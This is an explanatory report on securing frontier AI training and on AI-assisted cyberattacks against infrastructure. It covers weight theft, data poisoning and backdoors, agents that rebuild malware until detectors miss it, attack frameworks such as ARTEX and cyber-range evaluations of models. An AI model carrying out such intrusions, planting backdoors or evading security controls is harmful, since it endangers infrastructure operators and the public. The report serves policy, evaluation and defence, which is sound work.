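# Cybersecurity of Frontier AI Training: Protecting Models, Disclosing the Protections and Assessing the Threat to Critical Infrastructure

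## What is being protected, and why governments ask

Cybersecurity of frontier AI training means protecting the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, from theft and tampering while their developers build them. It is related to an older concern, the defence of critical infrastructure, meaning the power, water, health care, finance and communications systems whose failure would seriously harm a country. The two overlap because a model that can write software and find flaws in it can also help someone break into a computer network, including a hospital's or a power company's. An attacker may use an AI model against infrastructure, or try to steal or alter the model itself.

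American policy now treats these dangers together. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. One sentence of the order commits the government both to hardening public and private computer systems and to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) reads the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

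### Why a stolen model is more dangerous

Most people use a frontier model by sending requests over the internet to servers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can therefore try to stop attackers by checking who opens an account, filtering harmful requests and answers, watching for patterns of misuse and cutting off access. None of these safeguards apply if someone copies the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and runs the model on other servers.

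Someone who copies a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, to run it, according to RAND (2024), a US research organisation. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Building a leading system from scratch, by contrast, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science backed by some 30 governments.

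Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are stored in the weights, but they are fragile. Bengio and colleagues note that when anyone can download a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall it. The same is true of a stolen model, except that only the thief has it. Theft matters to the extent that the stolen model is better than what the thief could have downloaded for free, and RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model once its developer has published it.

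Altering a model can also give an attacker a way into infrastructure. The order asks federal officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including, where appropriate, "covered frontier models". These are models whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold set by the government. If someone had tampered with such a model during training, an organisation that installed it would be adding a compromised model to its own defences.

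### How a frontier model is made

Developers begin by collecting enormous quantities of text, code and images, removing duplicates and filtering out harmful material. A thief gains fairly little from the raw collection, since much of it comes from public websites or commercial sellers. The filters are more useful to a thief, because someone who knows what they let through can write material that will pass. Data collection is also the stage at which an outsider can most easily interfere, because anyone can publish a web page that a developer's software might collect.

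Developers also have code and methods to protect, including the architecture, the training programs and many small discoveries about what works. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of methods with the theft of weights. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas stolen methods help a thief build more models, but only if the thief already has the chips, data and engineers. A criminal gang would presumably want the weights, while a state with its own AI industry might prefer the methods. These are valuable because better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They are also harder to protect than weights, because they exist in documents, chat messages and people's heads. Experts at the researchers' workshop thought that some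 of the most important ideas in the field could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Pre-training, the first stage of training, brings data and code together on a cluster of chips. Bengio and colleagues put the scale at tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months. The software shows the model an example, measures its error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this across billions or trillions of examples. Some developers rent their clusters from a computing provider, whose staff and buildings then become part of the security problem. An intruder with wide access to the cluster could reach the data, code and weights in one place, and could copy them, change them or stop the training.

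Chips fail during a run of that length, so the training software regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Engineers use them to resume after a fault or to check the model's progress. Each checkpoint contains the full set of weights at that moment. A late checkpoint can do nearly everything the model will be able to do at the end of the run, and it has not yet been trained to refuse any requests, so it is useful to a thief even though training is unfinished. The size of frontier weights offers some protection, because an unauthorised copy of several terabytes is easier to notice or block than a copy of a page of code.

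Pre-training produces a base model, which developers refine in post-training. They train it further on selected examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specification. Most of the model's refusals come from this stage. An attacker who can reach the examples or the system that hands out rewards could also train their own preferences into the model. Post-training produces the final weights, which are the most valuable single object in the process because they contain the results of all the earlier spending. Developers then connect the model to filters, tools and a user interface to make a product.

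The developer's staff can use the model before its release, which may come much later. Bengio and colleagues write that the public and policymakers know especially little about this internal use. Once the model is in daily use, more people and machines need access to its weights, and the filters built for paying customers may not yet be in place. The most capable model in the world at any given time may be one that no outsider has examined.

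### Theft and tampering are different problems

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping information secret, from integrity, which means keeping it free of unauthorised changes. (They add availability, which means keeping a system running, but developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect that because outages cost them revenue.) Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality. The developer may not notice, because the original still works as before, and the harm comes from what others do with the copy. Tampering with the weights breaches integrity, because the model no longer behaves as the developer believes it does.

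Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests should catch most sabotage, but subversion is harder to find. The usual example is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears in its input, then does something else, such as writing code with a security flaw. A security tool can flag a changed line in conventional software, where people wrote every instruction, but a model's behaviour is spread across its learned numbers, and no one can simply read it from them.

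Banerjee and Aarne cite two examples of poisoned training data. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users get around the model's safety restrictions. In experiments by the AI company Anthropic, 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in a model, whether it had 600 million parameters (individual weights) or 13 billion. If that number stays flat as models grow, poisoning even the largest would take little effort. But 13 billion parameters is small by frontier standards, and neither example comes close to making a model secretly serve a foreign power. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at present, though they expect that to change as AI becomes central to weapons and their development.

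Guards, encryption and strict access rules can keep a model's weights secret, but they do nothing about poisoned data that the developer itself fed in months earlier. A developer's claims about these measures therefore don't show that the model is free of tampering. RAND's widely used study of weight security covers theft but not integrity, and Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent set of security levels for tampering.

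### Office computers and control systems

The US government counts 16 critical infrastructure sectors, from dams and chemical plants to banks and emergency services, and private companies own many of the systems in them. All 16 contain some operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes OT from the information technology (IT) of an ordinary office, which manages data.

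A town's water plant, for example, has office computers for email, billing and payroll. In the treatment hall, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water and sends the reading to a controller, a small dedicated computer. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the level an engineer has chosen, and opens or closes a dosing valve to bring the chlorine to that level. An operator watches all this on a screen and can change the set point from there.

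An intruder in a water utility's office network can read the mail, copy customers' bank details or lock the files and demand a ransom. That does damage, but the water keeps flowing because the billing system does not control the valves. To affect the water, the intruder has to find a path from the office network to the control network, work out which controller runs which pump, and know enough about water treatment to send a command that matters. Even then, an alarm may sound and an operator may switch the plant to manual running. Dragos, the security firm that published *AI in the Breach*, investigated a case in which intruders used commercial AI models to break into the office systems of a Mexican water utility and then tried to get into the control network. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* relays Dragos's finding that they failed.

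Some utilities, however, connect the operator's screen directly to the internet. EPA and CISA's *Internet-Exposed HMIs Pose Cybersecurity Risks to Water and Wastewater Systems* (2024) reports that in 2024 pro-Russian activists used such screens to push set points to the maximum, switch off alarms and change passwords to lock the operators out, which forced the utilities to run their plants by hand. Control systems are also hard to repair quickly. NIST gives their working life as 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. Many lack encryption or even password protection, and an operator may have to plan a shutdown weeks ahead to install a software fix.

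A model that can help someone break into office networks cannot necessarily help them control a pump, so assessors need to test the two abilities separately. But if a plant's control screen is exposed to the internet and has no password, an attacker needs little or no help from a model.

### Who asks, and what they have to judge

Several agencies do this work in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, decides which models count as covered frontier models under the order. Breaking Defense (2026) describes this as judging whether an AI could be a dangerously powerful tool for hackers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and advises infrastructure operators. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates attacks, including the intrusions at water systems in Michigan and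 Minnesota reported in AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models for the Commerce Department.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar testing for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.

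An official at any of these bodies first has to judge how capable a model is. For infrastructure, the useful measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it. Uplift depends on the attacker as well as the model, since help that greatly improves a novice's chances may do little for a state hacking unit.

The official must also judge how well the developer protects the model, and against which attackers. RAND's scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each tied to the strongest attacker it should stop. How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that governments often learn this only after training, or even after release. By then, checkpoints that could be stolen have existed for weeks or months. The developer therefore has to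 choose its defences based on a forecast of the model's abilities, and the official has to judge whether that forecast was reasonable.

The third judgment is whether to believe the developer's account, and it affects the other two. Much of the evidence about a company's security comes from the company itself. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required developers to tell the government how they protected training runs and weights, but a description of a safeguard is weak evidence that it works. Developers have good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, and commercial reasons to sound secure. Officials with access to a model can test what it does, but those tests won't reveal whether someone has copied the weights.

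## What criminals and state hackers have done with AI so far

Real attacks are the most direct evidence of uplift, and by December 2026 there had been many. Most public information about them comes from government warnings and from AI companies that caught customers misusing a model. Security firms have supplied some of the detail.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that this way of working had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

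The investigators describe uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. Speed is how fast an intruder gets from choosing a victim to reaching the goal, and scale is how many victims one operator can handle. Depth, a looser idea, is roughly how far the operator can get into a victim's systems or a specialist subject. These terms describe a case but don't produce a score.

### Where AI saves an attacker work

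An attack on a computer network usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker looks for organisations worth attacking and for weak points, such as a forgotten supplier portal or a password that a programmer left in published code. The work is tedious and splits easily into thousands of small searches, so it suits AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them act, read the result and choose the next step.

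Intruders next have to get in, which they mostly do by logging on with stolen passwords, exploiting a known flaw that the victim has not fixed, or tricking an employee. AI saves them time by writing the deceptive messages and reworking a failed attempt within seconds.

Once inside, an intruder has to make sense of an unfamiliar network, gain control of more powerful accounts and move from one machine to the next. This stage used to require experience because every organisation sets up its systems differently, and it is probably where AI saves the most skilled labour. Anthropic describes operators who often did not understand the networks they had entered. They gave the model a general goal, such as retrieving certain data, and let it study the network, write the scripts and keep trying until it succeeded. One group started with a single stolen developer key and had full control of a victim's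 cloud systems about three hours later.

The last stage of an attack is theft or disruption. Thieves once needed people to read through hundreds of gigabytes of stolen email, but a model can now sort it. Locking an organisation's files or knocking its website offline takes much the same skills as theft. Disrupting physical equipment also requires knowledge of the plant.

In the operations Anthropic studied, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Giving the AI more autonomy didn't necessarily lead to more harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions.

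### Espionage

The most elaborate operation in Anthropic's report was Russian. Anthropic considers it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the product's design, parts and suppliers. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority.

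The Russian group used AI at every stage, most notably to keep its malicious software from being detected. Security companies normally slow intruders down by learning to recognise their software, which forces the intruders to write something new. The group had agents check whether security products had begun to detect its tools. When a product did, the agents altered and rebuilt the tool until it was no longer detected, while the human operators mainly adjusted the workflows. Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can write them. This may not hold in practice, because defenders can also watch for suspicious behaviour, which is harder to disguise than a file.

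A second group, of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. Two members were undergraduates, and one member was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group kept AI agents running while its members were away. Some agents collected public military documents, and others took apart security products to look for zero-days, flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them. The group used its own laboratory to confirm several zero-days in one major security product. A separate search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

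Anthropic calls this espionage, and the document collection fits that description. But the company also found that the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, though its reconnaissance was worldwide. These findings leave it unclear whom the group was working for, if anyone.

### Criminals and a lone activist

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also entered airline systems that held tens of millions of passengers' records, and broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents used by one of these affiliates collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours with almost no human labour.

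In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets, and the activist broke into at least 14 of them. One set of stolen data contained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software and built a search engine over tens of millions of stolen records. The activist then put the search engine on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

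The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use an AI service. With a stolen key, someone else pays for the computing, and the attacker is harder to cut off because the activity appears to come from the key's owner, a legitimate customer.

One Russian-speaking criminal group that had targeted hotel booking platforms turned to the AI industry. It tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over keys to several AI providers, then attacked about thirty AI companies in around four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but it tried more than a dozen routes and all failed. Using an unreleased model is less valuable to an attacker than having a copy of its weights, but the case shows that ordinary criminals, not only governments, want models before their release.

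Anthropic knows more than a victim does about the AI's part in these attacks, because it can examine what the attackers asked Claude to do, but it knows less about the damage. For example, the claim that the ShinyHunters affiliates could remotely control the current in home car chargers comes from the criminals. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, and it chose notable cases instead of typical ones. All the cyber operations used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. The only misuse case of any kind that involved them was distillation, the training of another model on their outputs. The cases are therefore poor evidence of what attackers could do with the strongest models without those safeguards.

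### ARTEX and the warnings of late 2026

Attackers who lose access to Claude can use other tools and models. In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, in which a company asks someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one from another provider and states a goal in ordinary language. A team of agents then turns the goal into commands and runs them. Criminals and state hackers were using ARTEX by August.

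The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice dated 13 November, lists ten affected industries, including energy, health care, finance and government. It highlights two campaigns. In one, financially motivated attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. In the other, attackers went through ConnectWise, a cloud backup supplier, to reach its customers. Some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

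There are two versions of the FBI's account of the ConnectWise attack. In one, the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts. In the other, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), there were "attempted sign-ins" to the same number. Microsoft's description, as relayed in The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), matches the second version. In that description, the agents tried to sign in to that many accounts and got into some customers' systems through ConnectWise's own software identities. The 2,250 figure is best treated as the number of targets, and the number of victims is unknown and presumably much smaller.

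Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The security company CrowdStrike tied ARTEX to an October campaign by a China-based group it calls Vapor Panda. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malicious software at nine. A success rate of under five per cent would be poor for human specialists who had spent weeks on each target, but it matters less if agents can make the attempts with little human effort.

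Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models, were the most common on the attackers' ARTEX installations that investigators examined, so these attackers did not need to steal a frontier model. According to the FBI, attackers liked the price and ability of these Chinese models, which had no observable safeguards when a user described the job as penetration testing.

ARTEX also has weaknesses that help defenders. It generates a lot of conspicuous traffic, and in some intrusions ordinary security software on the victims' machines blocked its attempts to reach the servers that control the whole network. But defenders may not have time to respond to the alarms before the attackers finish.

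Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but this did little to stop its spread. The Hacker News reported that a survey had counted 8,427 publicly visible ARTEX control panels by late November, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the withdrawal. Researchers and legitimate testers run some of these panels, so the count measures the tool's spread rather than the number of attackers.

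At the start of December, CISA issued a broader warning, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which covers ARTEX and four similar tools. The agency says it has responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but it does not separate attempts from successful break-ins. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

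On 5 December the FBI, which now calls AI "super intelligence", published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It extends the November warning about ARTEX to all tools of that type, traces the wider campaigns back to at least October and adds law enforcement to the affected sectors. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) points out that the FBI identified no victims or culprits and announced no arrests.

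The FBI says investigators can recognise an AI-driven intrusion by very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords. Speed alone could come from an ordinary script, so the other two signs are stronger evidence. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in a victim's logs, although an attacker can change that. Agencies that rely on such signs will miss attackers who use AI carefully and may occasionally blame AI for conventional automation.

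Without a list of victims, the warnings are hard to connect to particular breaches. The departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture all disclosed intrusions that autumn, and Greig lists them beside CISA's alert without tying each one to AI. The link to AI is firmer for a few breaches. Bosch (2026) reported in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* that US officials believe attackers used ARTEX against systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, though the investigation is still open. Skinner notes that officials attributed most of the widespread technology outages in the same weeks to technical faults.

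Switzerland's cybersecurity agency has given more exact figures. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) cites a broadcast interview with the agency's director, Florian Schütz, on 26 November. He counted five confirmed attacks by AI agents, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, without causing major disruption. Swiss authorities have not named the victims, and the attackers remain unknown. Two days before the interview, the agency had written that the agents broke in every time, and it has not explained the change. The figures also don't measure how often such attacks succeed, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation that fended off an agent might never notice the attack, let alone report it.

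Italian and British authorities reported similar attacks that week. The Italian response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours. In Britain, some of the attacks took internet-facing services offline, disrupting office technology but not machinery.

### Attacks on physical equipment

Attackers can break into an infrastructure operator without reaching its operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps. The intruders at the Mexican water utility did not reach these systems, and none of the ARTEX or Swiss cases shows an effect on them.

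In August 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that attackers were directly targeting this widely used family of industrial controllers (PLCs). The attackers searched for controllers left open to the internet in energy, water, food and agriculture, chemicals and manufacturing. They used AI to write scripts that could read and change a controller's data, and disguised the scripts as monitoring tools.

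The agencies judged that the attackers were exploring their targets and preparing to cause damage later. They listed equipment failures and safety incidents as possible consequences, but reported none. Some news coverage didn't clearly distinguish preparation from damage. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, for example, had a headline about attackers hitting American infrastructure on an unprecedented scale. According to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, Siemens said that the warning described no new flaws in its controllers and that the attackers were using new methods to exploit poor configuration. Siemens has an interest in saying so, but the agencies also described attacks that relied on known flaws and weak or missing passwords.

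The attacks that had physical effects have a weaker connection to AI. In October 2026 hackers disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, and a wider wave of attacks across Europe followed in November. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security firm Recorded Future thinks GreenJuliett, an Iranian government-backed group also known as CyberAv3ngers, or one of its affiliates probably carried out two recent waves of attacks on European industrial systems. But the firm has not independently linked the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks or established whether AI played any part in them.

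There is better evidence that the group uses AI in general. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts linked to the group, whose hackers had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and develop scripts. Two years later Recorded Future found signs that the hackers had installed software for switching between several AI models. It also saw traffic between servers that probably belonged to the group and servers that host Claude. These findings are consistent with heavy use of AI in attacks, but the connections alone do not show what the hackers asked for. The closest thing to direct testimony comes from an Israeli incident responder, who said that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers quickly learn how to manipulate refrigeration equipment.

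The July 2026 attack on the control equipment of about 30 Minnesota community water systems showed signs of Iranian involvement, but nobody has publicly shown that the attackers used AI. They may not have needed it. The Virginia Department of Health's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises a US assessment that pro-Russian activists' attacks on exposed control devices were relatively unsophisticated, and it does not mention AI. So as of early December 2026, no public case has both a confirmed physical effect and a confirmed role for AI in causing it.

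### New ability or more volume

CISA believes these tools change only the speed of attacks and the number of targets, not the methods attackers use or the flaws they exploit. The FBI stresses that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex intrusions. Both can be true, because the tools may let inexperienced attackers use methods that security professionals already know.

AI seems to increase the abilities of individuals and small groups the most. The French-speaking activist built a custom search platform, developed a working exploit for an undocumented flaw and carried out more than a dozen intrusions, which Anthropic believes would previously have taken a team. How much AI helped depends on how skilled the activist already was, which cannot be determined from the results.

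Established criminals already knew how to steal data and extort money, and AI mostly lets them attack more victims. It lowers the cost of each attack but leaves the likely ransom about the same, so some victims who were once unprofitable to attack become profitable. This puts small utilities and rural hospitals at greater risk, because they have had little other protection.

State groups had skilled staff and money before AI, so AI also mostly gives them speed and volume. The search for zero-days may be an exception, although governments have bought and found them for decades and AI would only add to the supply. Besides the Changsha group's findings, Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had apparently discovered a zero-day with Cairn, another of the tools that CISA names, while breaking into universities in Asia.

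None of these judgments rests on a proper comparison, because nobody has measured how long the same attackers would have taken against the same victims without AI. Greig reports that firms that respond to break-ins told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. AI agents may explain much of the rise, but the United States was also at war with Iran. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics was increasing attacks on industrial systems more than AI was.

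Tufts also gave the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Claroty had spent six months studying the brand of refrigeration equipment that the European attackers hit, and it recreated that research with AI in 28 minutes for about six dollars. The comparison probably overstates AI's advantage, because Claroty already knew what a correct answer looked like and research is only one part of an attack. But even state hackers have often lacked knowledge of specialised equipment, and if AI can supply it that cheaply, industrial systems are where it would give them a new ability.

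## Testing whether a model can attack infrastructure

Officials need tests to judge a model before its release or to estimate what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Real attacks show only what criminals did with models they could already get, usually with the developer's safeguards still in place.

### From a scenario to a test

An evaluator begins with a scenario, such as a criminal group of modest skill using a model to cut the power to a town. The group would have to get into the power company's office network, take over more powerful accounts, find a path to the control network and send the right command to a breaker. The evaluator picks the stages where a model could make a difference and builds a task for each, with a result that a computer can check. Evaluators build imitations of real systems for these tasks because experimenting on a system in operation is unrealistic and sometimes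 hazardous, as *ICS-SimLab* (2025) notes in introducing a tool for simulating industrial control systems.

The simplest tests are short puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 short tasks of this general kind, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone like a data analyst, who knows computers but not security. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight require an expert with ten years or more.

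Short tasks are easy to repeat, which makes it easy to compare models released years apart. But the model usually works alone on them, so the score does not measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with AI than without it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) therefore overstates its case when it argues that these tasks match the separate skills of a cyberattack and so allow a "precise measurement" of what AI adds to a user's abilities. A model that can do each step of an attack may also fail to complete thirty of them in a row. UK AISI started building something larger because of the limits it found in its capture-the-flag tests, as one of its staff explained in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

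Exploit development is a harder test, in which the evaluator gives the model a known flaw and asks for working attack code. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 marks, for results ranging from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine.

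Real attackers also read a new patch, work out what it repaired and attack those who have not installed it. A utility that must wait weeks for a planned shutdown to install it is an easy target. But the patch indicates where the flaw is, so a high score does not show that the model could have found the flaw itself.

To test whether a model can find unknown flaws, an evaluator can have it search current software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, including one in a widely deployed database system. This evidence is the most realistic because the software is real, but the results depend heavily on the target. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Research & Development World, he said that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found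 one confirmed low-severity flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code, fewer than earlier AI tools had found. Those tools had presumably already found the easier ones.

Many weaknesses come from the way an organisation has set up its systems, or from two products that are secure separately but unsafe together. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes tests in which the security firm XBOW withheld resources from Mythos Preview to see which ones it relied on. Losing access to the running system hurt its results more than losing the source code, even where the flaw was purely in the code. A test that gives a model only files will therefore underestimate its ability.

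A cyber range combines these pieces in a simulated network, where the model has to carry out an attack step by step and recover when something fails. Of all these tests, a range comes closest to the scenario. But ranges are slow to build, so there are few of them, and a result may depend heavily on the quirks of one network.

### The first two British ranges

UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. The second is an industrial control system with a seven-step attack. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network.

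Each new generation of models did better on the corporate network. With 10 million tokens for reading, reasoning and issuing commands, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million also improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The relation was log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. Getting this improvement takes no skill, and a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. A range score therefore means little without the token budget, and an evaluator who stops early will underestimate what a patient attacker could do.

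The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which correspond to about six of the estimated 14 hours an expert would need for the whole attack. By that estimate, the first 22 steps would take a person about 16 minutes each, and the last ten about 48 minutes each. Counting steps therefore overstates the progress of a model that stops partway. The hours are also rough, since AISI later put the same attack at about 20 hours.

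The models did badly on the industrial range. The most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps and none got past the third, though they were the first to complete any steps reliably. An official reading these results in early 2026 could reasonably have concluded that no tested model could attack industrial equipment by itself.

### Later models

That conclusion held for about three months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate range, The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed the industrial range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

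Three successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the result shows that Mythos Preview can succeed but is weak evidence of how often it would. The change between checkpoints matters more for anyone supervising training, because a developer can test a model, keep training it and end up with a noticeably more dangerous one under the same name.

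UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, and UK AISI published the first results on 1 December. The range imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power plant as its name might suggest. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate weak route, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), so a model has to find a way through that nobody intended.

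GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. The five hours in the headline refers to the best run, which cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

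GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. But the institute says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a failure may only mean that the evaluator didn't try hard enough.

A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had planned, so they effectively started with a foothold, although they had no passwords. The score of 12 out of 12 therefore measures how well GPT-6.2 Astra moves through a network once inside, and is weaker evidence of its ability to break in. The next version of the range will test the two skills separately. A network may not be safe for long from a model that is poor at breaking in, because many attackers now start with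 stolen passwords or keys.

Nobody was defending the networks while the models worked. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and on The Last Ones a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. If a model succeeds three times in ten and can retry freely, it has an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries, but on a monitored network its first failure might get it thrown out.

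How reassuring this is depends on whether real defenders would notice an attack. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which CISA specialists, acting as attackers, took control of the whole network domain in both organisations. Only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to represent a country, but a test without defenders may be realistic for some small utilities, though it is too easy for a large grid operator with staff on duty all night. Automatic defences may not stop an attack either. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that models altered their attack code to get past the security software on a machine.

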